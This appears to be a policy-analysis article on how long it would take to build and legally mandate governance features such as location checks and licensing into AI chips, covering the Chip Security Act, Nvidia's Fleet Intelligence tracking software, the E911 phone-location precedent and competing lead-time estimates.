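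Chips that make up a small share of the world total can also form a large cluster at one site. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. If each did half the work of an H100, 160,000 of them would equal 80,000 H100s, nearly as many as developers typically use for frontier training. Huawei is also looking for customers in Malaysia and Egypt, so a buyer who objected to governance features on American chips might have another supplier. American rules cannot put these features in Huawei's chips, so China would have to agree to them, and it would probably want a say in the design.

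### Buying before the deadline

Buyers who expect the feature to make chips less useful have a reason to buy chips without it while that is still legal. For most buyers this reason is weak, because the feature would add little to the price and wouldn't affect ordinary work, and buying early means getting an older chip. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing power each year, a company that bought a year early would get 29% less for its money. The buyers with a strong motive are those who fear being cut off through the feature and those who plan to break the rules. Many governments could afford 100,000 H100s, which would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each.

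Buyers have stockpiled chips before earlier export rules took effect. In May 2020 the US government announced that foreign factories using American equipment would need a licence to make Huawei's chips, and allowed 120 days for orders already in production. Huawei stocked up before the September cut-off. More than three years later, the analysis firm TechInsights opened a Huawei laptop and found a processor that TSMC had made in 2020. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese firms had been stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory since early that year because they expected US export controls, which came that December.

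Sales of chipmaking machines also suggest stockpiling, though less clearly. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, as Dutch licensing rules came into force, but ASML said it was mostly filling older orders. These cases show that stockpiling happens, but it is hard to tell from them how much extra buying a deadline causes, because Chinese demand was rising anyway. They also concern rules that stopped sales altogether, and a rule that only added a feature would give buyers less reason to hurry.

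Governments can limit the rush by giving little notice. In October 2023 the United States published its tighter chip rules with a 30-day delay, then told Nvidia within a week that they applied immediately. A hardware mandate can't take effect that quickly, because chipmakers need about three years' warning to design a large function into a chip. Buyers get the same three years to prepare.

Stockpiling before the rule takes effect would still have only a modest effect on coverage. If buyers bring forward a quarter of the computing power they would have bought in the rule's first year, the starting stock without the feature would be 140 units instead of 100, assuming 2.6-fold growth a year. Coverage would then reach 90% about four months late. Factories for advanced chips have little spare capacity, so one buyer's stockpile would partly come out of other buyers' orders. The danger is greater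 if one determined owner gets the extra chips than if thousands of companies each buy a few.

The rule's effect also depends on whether it bans making chips without the feature or only developing new designs without it, a distinction made in Forecasting AI Futures. The second, weaker ban would leave old designs on sale, possibly for years. Nvidia, for example, was still shipping Hopper products four years after their launch. A stricter approach would regulate use as well as sale. If nobody could legally run a large cluster of chips without the feature after a certain date, a stockpile would lose most of its value to anyone who planned to operate openly. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar measure, an international limit on the size of such clusters that members could tighten if oversight worked badly. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would still have to find any secret stockpile.

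### How much coverage each policy needs

Export rules that rely on location checks can work even when few of the world's chips are covered. The same is true of what Aarne and Petrie call targeted deployment, in which only certain users or sites have to install the feature. To show that one laboratory follows its safety commitments, for example, regulators need to cover that laboratory's chips and check that it isn't using others. But Aarne and Petrie expect most policies to need some assurance about the rest of the world.

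For a limit on training runs, the size of the largest cluster of uncovered chips matters more than the percentage of chips covered. To exceed a cap of 10^26 operations within a year, a developer would need about 3,200 H100s running at full speed. A cap of 10^27 would take 32,000, and a cap of 10^28 would take 320,000. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so a developer would need more chips in practice, but one willing to train for longer than a year could use fewer.

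A regulator enforcing a cap of 10^28 could therefore concentrate on the few sites with hundreds of thousands of chips and ignore most of the chips already installed. With a cap of 10^26, it would have to account for every group of a few thousand chips, each less than 0.01% of the 50 million H100-equivalents. It would also have to watch for developers who link several smaller sites. Aarne and Petrie think that training a leading model across large numbers of home computers will probably never be feasible, so they would exempt consumer graphics cards.

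Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing power each year, so a cap that stayed at 10^27 would gradually allow more dangerous models. Aarne and Petrie reply that the largest developers benefit from the same improvements and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones, so it is enough to govern the frontier as it advances. That depends on defence keeping up. If an ability such as designing a biological weapon is dangerous even when others have better models, regulators have to lower the cap and find smaller clusters.

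A worldwide ban on some use of AI would need the highest coverage. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but running or adapting one takes far fewer. Aarne and Petrie note that compromising a single device might be enough to extract a powerful model. If 99% of the 50 million H100-equivalents had the feature, the other 1% would fill more than 60,000 servers with eight H100s each. Governance features could limit the scale of violations, but to prevent small ones, governments would also need to control who can obtain the models.

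## How long a legal requirement takes to bind

Chipmakers are unlikely to build in a feature their customers dislike unless a law requires it, so the wait for such a feature includes the time it takes to pass and apply the law. A requirement binds once companies can no longer lawfully ship a chip without the feature. For example, the US Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to confirm that AI chips sent abroad have not ended up in China or another barred destination. If it becomes law in December 2026, companies will have to comply by about December 2027, two years and seven months after its introduction, even though the feature needs no new hardware.

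### Nineteen months in Congress

Cotton's bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), went to the Senate Banking Committee on 8 May 2025. A week later four Republicans and four Democrats, led by Representative Bill Huizenga, introduced the House's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In August Huizenga drafted a version for that year's defence bill, but Congress passed that bill without it. Senator Elizabeth Warren later blamed lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for the loss of that year's limits on chip exports (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

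The bill moved again in March 2026, after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later, on 26 March. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, while The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* gives a count of 42 to 0. The committee was also responding to a House investigation that had concluded that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

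Supporters then went back to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century and which often carries measures that might never get a vote of their own. Huizenga filed a new version of their proposal as an amendment on 28 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the Senate failed to open debate on its version of the defence bill on 14 July, and that the House passed its version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212.

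By 11 November the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had commented on the measures without endorsing them. On 3 December the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, agreed to put all three in the final package, according to people familiar with the talks cited by Eastland. They also said that the bills had changed very little. As of 4 December, both houses still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it.

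A scandal probably shortened the process. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, told an interviewer that support among his colleagues grew after reports in November about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that US prosecutors are investigating over suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A less topical bill would probably take longer than nineteen months, and many bills never become law.

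### The deadlines in each version

The sponsors have given companies more time since the first version. Cotton's bill required location checks within 180 days of becoming law. A draft of the *Chip Security Act* from July 2025 extended this to a year, and later versions kept the year. Huizenga's draft for the 2025 defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), and his 2026 amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), also delayed the study of stronger mechanisms. The periods in the first two columns of dates run from the day the Act becomes law:

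| Version | Location check or equivalent | Study of stronger mechanisms | Stronger mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, May 2025 | 180 days | 1 year | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate, within 2 years of the study |
| Huizenga's draft, August 2025 | 1 year | 2 years | Commerce must require any it identifies, within 2 years of the study |
| Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 | 1 year | 2 years | Commerce may require them, within 2 years of the study |

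The latest date for stronger mechanisms has moved from three years after enactment to four, and the Commerce Department no longer has to require them. Cotton's bill required the department to study ways of verifying what a chip computes and ways of changing how an illegally acquired chip works. Huizenga's two versions omit both topics, though a limit on AI training would need these functions.

Congress could still change the deadlines before the final vote. If the final law keeps those in the June 2026 amendment and the president signs it in mid-December 2026, the department will have to report on possible mechanisms by mid-July 2027 and propose a rule by mid-September. The final rule and the requirement will both be due in mid-December 2027. If the department waits until the deadline to propose the rule, it will have about three months to collect comments, answer them and finish the rule.

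On the same assumptions, the study of stronger mechanisms is due in December 2028 and the last date for requiring them is December 2030. If the department announced a requirement right after the study that took effect two years later, chipmakers would have less than the roughly three years they need to design a large function into a chip. Unless they started work before the department decided, the second stage would also have to rely on software, firmware, parts outside the main chip or functions already in the chip's design.

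These dates are all deadlines for the Commerce Department, which could miss them. The 2026 amendment also lets the department waive the requirements if they unduly burden American firms' competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if other export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. To do so, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed numerical justification.

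A government can move faster without a new law. In November 2026 the department tightened its rules on renting chips abroad, to stop Chinese firms from using clusters that could train advanced models. The rules took effect on 19 November, according to TecnoAndroid. But a department can withdraw a rule as quickly as it made one. Nvidia has said it supports a law that would explicitly back these rules.

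### What companies can do within a year

A one-year deadline rules out new circuits, because the designs of chips launching in 2027 are probably final. The 2026 amendment allows for this by calling for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, and it does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical hardware changes.

The amendment instead lists several methods that companies could use on existing chips:

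- Inspectors could visit the buyer's site from time to time and count the chips.
- An American company, its subsidiary or another trusted firm could certify that it still controls all its chips abroad.
- Companies could use the timed exchange of signals, through software or firmware.
- The department could approve other methods that give significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

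The department could set different methods for different regions and companies. An American cloud company with data centres in Europe might only have to certify its stock, while a little-known reseller in a country with a smuggling problem might have to accept both signals and inspections. This would reduce the cost for large, closely watched companies.

Inspection would not need many people. If one inspector could check the serial numbers of 1,000 chips a day, about five full-time inspectors could check a million exported chips once a year, not counting travel. The larger problems are getting access to the sites and knowing what happens between visits. An owner could move chips the day after an inspection, or show the same servers to inspectors at two sites.

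Nvidia's experience with Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to check a customer's stock. In the autumn of 2026, Huang said Nvidia had counted all its GPUs in Megaspeed's deployments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips, but had found no proof. He also said that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments could not be carried out, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

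The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would not apply to chips in the United States, or to chips already abroad that stay with the same owner. The department would get a separate power to verify the location and ownership of exported chips, and to record where each one is and who uses it. That record could become the start of an international registry, which would be useful to a later treaty even if the signals never became compulsory for older chips.

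### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. The lawmakers who wrote the bill had said since May 2025 that the necessary technology already existed, but Nvidia never confirmed this in public.

Foster says that it did so in private. He told MIT Technology Review, as Infobae reported, that in technical discussions Nvidia's representatives responded to the requirements with something like "yes, of course we can do that". He said they never put anything in writing, and that he hadn't asked why Nvidia did not adopt tracking voluntarily if it was possible. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and has an interest in showing that it is practical, so his account is weak evidence by itself.

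Nvidia's own product is better evidence, because by the time the association objected, the company had already introduced software that could show which country a chip was in. The objection makes more sense if it is about reliability. Nobody had run such a system on millions of chips belonging to companies with different security rules, and an exporter could have faced penalties for false alarms or customer tampering. Physical audits are plainly feasible, so "infeasible" could apply only to some of the methods on the list. The association could still fairly argue that a method that works in a demonstration can fail as a legal requirement.

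At the December hearing, Huang said Nvidia's global supply chain made it "difficult", if not "impossible", to tell exactly where its chips end up. Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026) also quoted him as saying that no company alone could stop smuggling. This can be true even though tracking software exists, because the software reports only on chips whose operators run it. Huang said the smuggling happened further down the chain, among the customers of Nvidia's customers' customers. A law could help by making each buyer responsible for the next, which Nvidia cannot do through contracts with its direct customers alone.

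Both sides accept that the first requirement should not include a kill switch, a function that lets someone disable a chip remotely. Nvidia opposes such switches, and the 2026 amendment does not direct the department to require them or any other mechanism that could hinder the chip's operation. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to avoid them, because a buyer who suspected a hidden switch might choose Huawei. TRT World reported that China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as back doors for the United States, which the company denied.

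Another argument against such a switch is that anyone who stole its signing keys might be able to shut down thousands of customers at once. Requiring several parties to approve each licence, as CNAS suggested, would reduce that risk. Without the switch, though, a regulator who finds a smuggled chip in Shanghai can only punish the companies that handled it or ask China to return it.

Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. If the bill took 19 months, as the Chip Security Act did, it would become law in about August 2028. If it required new hardware, the chipmakers' three years might not start until then.

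### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's tracking software went from optional to a condition of doing business in about a year. In December 2025, Nvidia was privately demonstrating a software update that located chips by timing their signals to its servers. The update relied on the protected computing functions in Nvidia's newest chips. The first version was meant for Blackwell, and Nvidia was looking for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

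The product became Fleet Intelligence. Data-centre operators install a program that sends information about their chips' health, power use and workload to an Nvidia cloud service. The program has public code and cannot change how a chip runs or switch it off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, explained that Nvidia chose this design to avoid fears about back doors. She also thought the software would do little against smuggling, because operators could decline to install it.

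Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's list of supported chips includes Hopper but not Ampere, so the A100 is still not supported. In early November Nvidia was reportedly telling cloud companies in Southeast Asia that they had to enrol to become official partners, who get better access to scarce chips. For everyone else the software was still voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive the location of every chip that ran it.

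On 30 November, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia extended the requirement to some specialist AI cloud companies elsewhere outside the United States, so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia said it would also visit customers after delivery to check that chips were still at their authorised sites. It gave no start date and has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalties customers would face, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

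A private requirement like this doesn't need a vote or a public consultation, and Nvidia has a strong means of enforcing it, since it can refuse to sell more chips. But the company could soften the terms as quickly as it imposed them when political pressure fades. A law would make the terms harder to change and extend them to Nvidia's competitors.

The tool's 100,000-plus GPUs are about 0.4% of the roughly 25 million AI chips in the world at the end of 2026. Even if they were all B300s, they would equal 250,000 H100s, or 0.5% of the world's installed AI computing power. At the 2026 growth rate, the world adds that much in about three days.

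The tool is aimed at smuggling, so comparing its coverage with the whole installed base is harsh. The five largest owners, with 71% of the computing power, are American companies and not the main concern. The other 29% would still come to about 14.5 million H100-equivalents, and the tool would cover less than 2% of that. Nvidia has not said how many of the 100,000 GPUs are outside the United States, so the share covered among foreign cloud companies could be lower or higher.

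The number could rise quickly now, because operators only have to install a program on servers they already own. Smugglers will not install it, but making it compulsory would still help inspectors find smuggled chips. While the software was voluntary, a chip that did not report might have belonged to a company that had chosen not to install it. If every legitimate foreign buyer has to report, inspectors can compare the chips Nvidia sold with the chips that report, and visit the owners of the rest. This works only if the requirement covers nearly all such buyers and inspectors make those visits.

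### Locatable mobile phones

The United States has previously required companies to add a location function to a widely used device. In June 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, issued the Enhanced 911 (E911) rule, which ordered mobile networks to tell emergency call centres where a caller was. By April 1998 networks had to pass on the caller's number and the location of the mast handling the call. By October 2001 they had to locate the phone itself, to within 125 metres in about two-thirds of cases.

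The commission expected networks to locate phones by measuring their signals at several masts. In 1999 it also allowed phones that could locate themselves, which in practice meant phones with satellite positioning receivers. Carriers that chose this route had to begin selling locatable phones by October 2001, make all their new digital phones locatable by the end of 2002, and get locatable phones to 95% of their customers by the end of 2005.

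The large carriers missed the 2001 timetable, and the FCC agreed to later dates. In 2004 Congress told the FCC to give small carriers more time where strict enforcement would have reduced access to emergency services. At the end of 2005 Sprint Nextel, Alltel and U.S. Cellular were still short of 95%. The FCC rejected their argument that customers were keeping old phones longer than expected. In August 2007, 20 months after the deadline, it proposed fines totaling about $3 million, a small sum for companies of their size.

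Even on paper, the first compulsory sales came more than five years after the rule, and coverage of 95% of customers came nine and a half years after it. The time customers took to replace their phones accounted for only part of this. The FCC allowed three years between the date when all new phones had to be locatable and the date for 95% coverage, although carriers had a head start from earlier sales. At the 2026 growth rate, AI chips would take about as long to go from zero to 95% coverage. Most of the delay for phones came before that three-year period, while companies were developing the technology and the regulator was still changing the rule to fit it.

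A requirement for AI chips could take more or less time to bind than the one for phones. Phone owners wanted emergency services to find them and had no reason to sabotage the feature, while some chip owners would have a reason to. But a handful of firms design nearly all AI chips and a few large companies own most of them, so a regulator would have far fewer parties to deal with.

In 1996 the FCC set an accuracy standard that the industry could not yet meet and gave it five years to comply, but the deadline slipped. The Chip Security Act would instead accept whatever methods work on the day it becomes law and give companies one year to comply. Its deadline is therefore easier to meet, but companies could meet it with methods that would not stop a determined cheat.

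Whoever receives the information also has to be ready. Seven years after the FCC issued its rule, fewer than one in five emergency call centres could receive precise locations, because many still needed new equipment and money to pay for it. By the end of 2027, the Commerce Department would need a system for collecting reports on exported chips and staff to investigate the missing ones.

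## Working back from the date of need

If chip firms began work in January 2027 on building a governance feature into new chips, Petrie and Aarne's estimate implies that those chips would displace the older ones between September 2030 and late 2034. These dates don't allow for any research needed first or the time it takes to pass a law. It is therefore already too late to build features into nearly all chips for a treaty that needs them by the start of 2030. Such a treaty would have to rely on inspectors, software or hardware added to existing chips.

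### What the published totals count

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years is the sum of one to four years to change all the leading chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones. It excludes the time for anything that has to happen before manufacturers begin active work, such as passing a law to compel an unwilling manufacturer.

Ansari's figures for development and deployment, which he credits to CNAS, total five and a half to eight years. CNAS's own summary gives a development time but no deployment time, so the four years for deployment depend on his account. Four years is close to the top of Petrie and Aarne's range for displacing old chips, so it is a reasonable allowance if growth in computing power slows.

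*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the shortest total, two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time to saturate the world's stock. The low end is hard to believe because it leaves no time for design. At the 2026 growth rate, even if every new chip had a feature from the first day, chips with that feature would take two years to reach about 85% of computing power. The high end leaves about two and a half years for design, which is still less than a leading AI chip usually takes.

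Forecasting AI Futures gives the longest total, six to twelve years from early 2026 for tamper-proof features in the major data centres, including three to seven years for development. The article reads CNAS as allowing four to eight years for tamper-proofing and subtracts one for progress since 2024. However, CNAS's summary allows 18 months to four years for tamper evidence and tamper-proofing together. Ansari's figures for development and deployment also add up to eight years, the top of the article's four-to-eight-year range. If that range already includes deployment, the article's total counts deployment twice.

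The other three to five years are for replacing the chips, and this estimate is also cautious. The article calculates that manufacturers could reproduce the computing power of the major data centres in about 1.4 years, then raises the figure to allow for slower production, delivery and installation.

| Estimate | What it covers | Years | Clock starts | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne | Feature built into new chips, which displace old ones | 3.7–7.9 | Manufacturers begin active work | Earlier research and legislation |
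| Ansari, citing CNAS | Development by leading firms, then wide deployment | 5.5–8 | Firms begin development | Legislation |
| Scher and Thiergart | New chips with stronger security, until they saturate the stock | 2–5 | Work begins | Winning political support |
| Forecasting AI Futures | Tamper-proof features in major data centres | 6–12 | Early 2026 | About a year to draft the policy |

The four totals rest on far fewer independent judgements. Ansari and Forecasting AI Futures both took their development times from CNAS, and Scher and Thiergart drew on CNAS and on Petrie's earlier work. Petrie and Aarne's total is the easiest to work with, because they show its parts and say when the period begins.

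### Which stretches can overlap

Some of the work can overlap, so adding up the stages overstates the wait. Suppose research takes two years, Congress takes 19 months (as it would for the Chip Security Act), design takes three years, and the new chips need two and a half years to reach 90% coverage. Done one after another, these stages take about nine years. If legislators draft the rule during the research, the total falls to seven and a half years. If chip architects also start planning during the last year of research, it falls to six and a half.

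Both overlaps have risks. Legislators who write a rule before the research is finished may ask for something nobody can build, and architects who start early may leave too little room for the feature. CNAS's proposed security module would reduce both risks, because legislators would only have to require the module and could debate limits on training while factories made it.

Design and legislation are harder to overlap. A manufacturer can start designing before a law passes, but it would be spending money to meet a rule that may never be adopted. Turnover cannot overlap with any earlier stage, since it begins only when chips with the feature ship. Governments can avoid that wait only by having old chips retrofitted or scrapped early. Teams can prepare retrofits while the new chips are still being designed.

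A treaty may also need things with long lead times that are not included in any of the four totals. Scher and Thiergart list several that would need early work. One is a data centre that rival states both trust, where inspectors could rerun part of a declared training job to check that the developer had described it honestly. Constructing the building would be easier than assuring each side that no company in the supply chain had put a back door in the chips, which could take years of joint work.

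Their list also includes a chip that can run AI models but is useless for training them. They expect it to take at least two years to develop and test, and longer to manufacture in quantity, and they warn that it may be impossible. Protecting a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft by the most capable states could take many years. Governments could pursue all of these alongside chip design, so they would lengthen the total time only if started late.

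### The subtraction

By Petrie and Aarne's total, manufacturers have to begin between early 2024 and spring 2028 to have a feature ready at the start of 2032, and between early 2027 and spring 2031 to have it ready at the start of 2035. A programme that starts by the earlier date in each range finishes in time even if everything takes as long as Petrie and Aarne allow, while one that starts on the later date finishes in time only if everything goes as fast as they think possible.

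The retrofit column in the table below uses Petrie and Aarne's two to four years. The firmware figure comes from *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), in which Petrie proposed an operating licence that needs no new hardware. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, but warned that the estimate was rough because chip designs are secret. He thought the work would probably be simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some graphics cards in 2021, because a licence check doesn't have to recognise what the chip is computing. But quick fixes can fail. Within weeks of launching the first card with the mining limit, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed it in some configurations.

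The table adds a year to Petrie's six months for owners to install the update, the same time that the Chip Security Act would give exporters. It shows when work has to begin:

| Needed at the start of | Built into new chips (3.7–7.9 years) | Retrofitted hardware (2–4 years) | Firmware (1.5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Early 2022 to spring 2026 | January 2026 to January 2028 | Mid-2028 |
| 2032 | Early 2024 to spring 2028 | January 2028 to January 2030 | Mid-2030 |
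| 2035 | Early 2027 to spring 2031 | January 2031 to January 2033 | Mid-2033 |
| 2047 | Early 2039 to spring 2043 | January 2043 to January 2045 | Mid-2045 |

A start in January 2027 falls within the range for 2032, but that doesn't make success likely. Suppose, as an illustration, that every value in each of Petrie and Aarne's two ranges is equally likely, and that the length of the design stage is unrelated to the length of turnover. The whole process would then take 5.8 years on average. A programme that began in January 2027 would have about a 23% chance of finishing by the start of 2032, 57% by the start of 2033 and 89% by the start of 2034.

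Those odds are probably too optimistic for a large function. A large function required in 2027 would first appear in Nvidia's chips in about 2030 and reach 90% coverage two and a half to five years later, between mid-2032 and 2035, depending on growth. Reaching 90% by September 2030, the low end of Petrie and Aarne's range, would require the new chips to replace the old ones within months of going on sale.

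The dates move back further if manufacturers wait for legislation. If they started work only when Representative Foster's planned licensing bill became law, perhaps in August 2028, they would finish between spring 2032 and mid-2036, based on Petrie and Aarne's figures.

A compulsory firmware feature would take longer to legislate than to build. The Chip Security Act would take two years and seven months from introduction to compliance, and engineers could do their six months of work within that time. On the same timeline, a feature needed at the start of 2032 would require a bill to be introduced by about June 2029, a year before the table's start date for engineering. The table's date is right only for a feature that chip firms adopt voluntarily or that a government can require under powers it already has.

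The retrofit dates could be earlier or later. Petrie and Aarne leave out the time needed to refit servers. If that added a year, the safe start date for a need in 2032 would move from January 2028 to January 2027. Scher and Thiergart's shorter estimate, one to three years to add a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips, would roughly cancel the extra year. Forecasting AI Futures gives three to eight years for tamper-evident retrofits, by adding one to four years of development to Petrie and Aarne's two to four. Petrie and Aarne already count from the start of the project, so that sum probably includes development twice.

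### When the features might be needed

Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive differ by about two decades, and people often state them as dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. Forecasting AI Futures assumes a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 without defining the term. The figure is one forecaster's judgement, used as an input to another calculation.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with strong records, uses a demanding definition, under which an AI system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median forecaster in 2047, assuming it happens before 2100. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert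 is substantially underestimating progress.

If a regulator needed the features at the start of 2030, a retrofit project would have to begin by January 2028 and go as fast as Petrie and Aarne think possible. Features built into new chips would arrive too late. If the need came in 2047, manufacturers could wait until 2039 and still have 7.9 years. The forecast therefore matters far more than the choice of published lead time, since the lead times differ by a few years.

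The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. The institute's definition requires an AI system to be an excellent lawyer, but a system that can design a pathogen or break into a power grid is dangerous even if it practices law poorly. CNAS wrote in January 2024 that the need for highly effective controls could become acute within several years if capabilities and national security risks kept growing at the pace of 2022 and 2023. It did not tie that need to AGI.

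Export controls have needed a way to locate chips since October 2022, so for that purpose the date of need has already passed.

A treaty probably has to be in place before AGI arrives. Forecasting AI Futures puts the chance of a US–China treaty on AI development by 2030 at 30% if AGI has not arrived by then and 10% if it has, because its arrival could raise tensions and disrupt negotiations. These are guesses, and governments might instead negotiate seriously only after a shock. But if the forecast is right, a verification system that is ready only when AGI arrives might have no treaty to verify.

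Hardware can stay in use for years, which is another reason for an early date. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies were planning huge data centres for 2025 to 2030, and developers might still be using that hardware when the most consequential AI arrived, even if that was several years later. The strength of this argument depends on how fast computing power grows. If it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips installed by the end of 2029 would make up only about 15% of the total two years later. If growth slowed to 1.2-fold a year in 2030, they would still make up about 69%, assuming that none were retired.

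Better algorithms also raise the coverage a late programme needs. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. If that continued for five years, a model that needed 100,000 H100s in 2027 would need about 400 in 2032. Coverage of 90% might be enough to control that model in 2027 but not in 2032, when a few hundred uncovered chips could train it.

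A government can allow for all this by setting the date of need some years before its forecast. With a three-year margin, a forecast of 2047 would put the date of need in 2044, and manufacturers would have to begin between early 2036 and spring 2040. A forecast of 2030 would put it in 2027, when only inspections and the simplest software could be ready.

### Software now, retrofits next, new chips later

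Since the date is so uncertain, the usual proposal is to deploy in stages. Forecasting AI Futures follows CNAS's order of firmware, tamper-evident hardware and tamper-proof hardware, and would start with the major data centres. If work on all three stages began in January 2027, they would arrive roughly as follows:

| Stage | Expected date | Whom it could restrain |
|---|---|---|
| Software and firmware | Ready by mid-2027, installed by mid-2028 | Companies that answer to a regulator |
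| Retrofitted hardware with tamper-evident seals | Ready between 2029 and 2031, then installed in servers | Owners who allow inspections and fear being caught |
| Functions built into new chips | On sale from about 2030, with 90% coverage between mid-2032 and 2035 | Potentially owners who refuse inspections, if the tamper-proofing works |

Inspections and changes to data-centre networks could fill some of the gaps between stages. Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments agreed to them, and that more access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. They also favour limits on the links between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could keep fast connections to one another but have only a slow connection to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data, but it could not efficiently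 join a large training run, because the groups would have to keep exchanging updates to billions of parameters. They believe that operators could set this up with minor changes to existing equipment, and that inspectors would not need to see any code.

They also describe a system that recognises approved work by its pattern of power use and network traffic, and think it could be ready in less than two years. Operators would run each type of job once with inspectors present so that the system could learn its pattern. Inspectors would then follow up only when a data centre's activity matched no approved pattern. Producing the monitoring equipment in quantity could take months or years more, and each new type of job would require another look at the code. The number of false alarms would depend on how much a single job's pattern varies, which nobody yet knows.

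O'Gara and colleagues also prefer methods that avoid significant changes to the chip. But some owners won't admit inspectors, and for them the alternatives to new chips are weak. The staged approach therefore delays reliance on new chips without delaying the work on them. If engineers began designing the new functions only after the retrofits were finished, in 2029 at the earliest, the chips would go on sale in about 2032 instead of 2030.

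### Whether each stage helps the next

Much of the early technical work carries over. Petrie and Aarne expect software that checks whether a training job follows the rules to work later on dedicated hardware, if that hardware has access to the same information. They also want the security processor for a network card to be designed for reuse elsewhere in the server or as a separate chiplet beside the AI chip. Physical protection benefits much less, because writing a firmware licence doesn't teach engineers how to seal a chip without trapping its heat.

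An early stage can also give chipmakers a commercial reason to start the next. CNAS recommended that the Commerce Department base export licences on each chip's security features, so that a firm with better protection could sell in riskier places. It also suggested a public prize for finding security flaws in existing AI chips, which would show whether firmware was good enough for a given market. Chipmakers would then have a reason to develop tamper-evident hardware before anyone required it.

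Without such an incentive, early results have not always led to more work. Two non-profit funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, gave flexHEG projects about $4 million in November 2024, and researchers demonstrated a prototype the same month. Forecasting AI Futures found no active flexHEG project about a year later and attributed this to weak incentives to adopt the technology. The grants were less than half the smallest budget Petrie and Aarne recommended.

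Forecasting AI Futures also estimates how the likelihood of one stage changes with another. It puts the chance that the United States and China sign an AI treaty involving hardware features by 2030 at about 15%, rising to about 30% if tamper-evident features are available by 2029. It gives tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware a 70% chance of being on the market by 2030 if governments launch a significant initiative, and 15% if they don't. By the article's own account, these numbers rest largely on intuition. They also don't show that the hardware would make a treaty more likely, since governments worried enough to pay for it would be more likely to sign a treaty anyway.

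An early stage may also weaken demand for a later one. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act kept its location checks, which companies can meet with existing chips, but weakened and postponed the stronger mechanisms. This may be due more to lobbying than to complacency.

Private versions could have the same effect. One reader of the Forecasting AI Futures article objected that if one or two chip designers introduced their own features before any law existed, opponents of regulation would argue that the industry was already regulating itself. A government standard would probably differ from the private designs, so firms that had already built theirs would have to redo the work. Nvidia can cite its tracking software as evidence of self-regulation, but the software also makes it harder for chip firms to claim that location checks are impossible.

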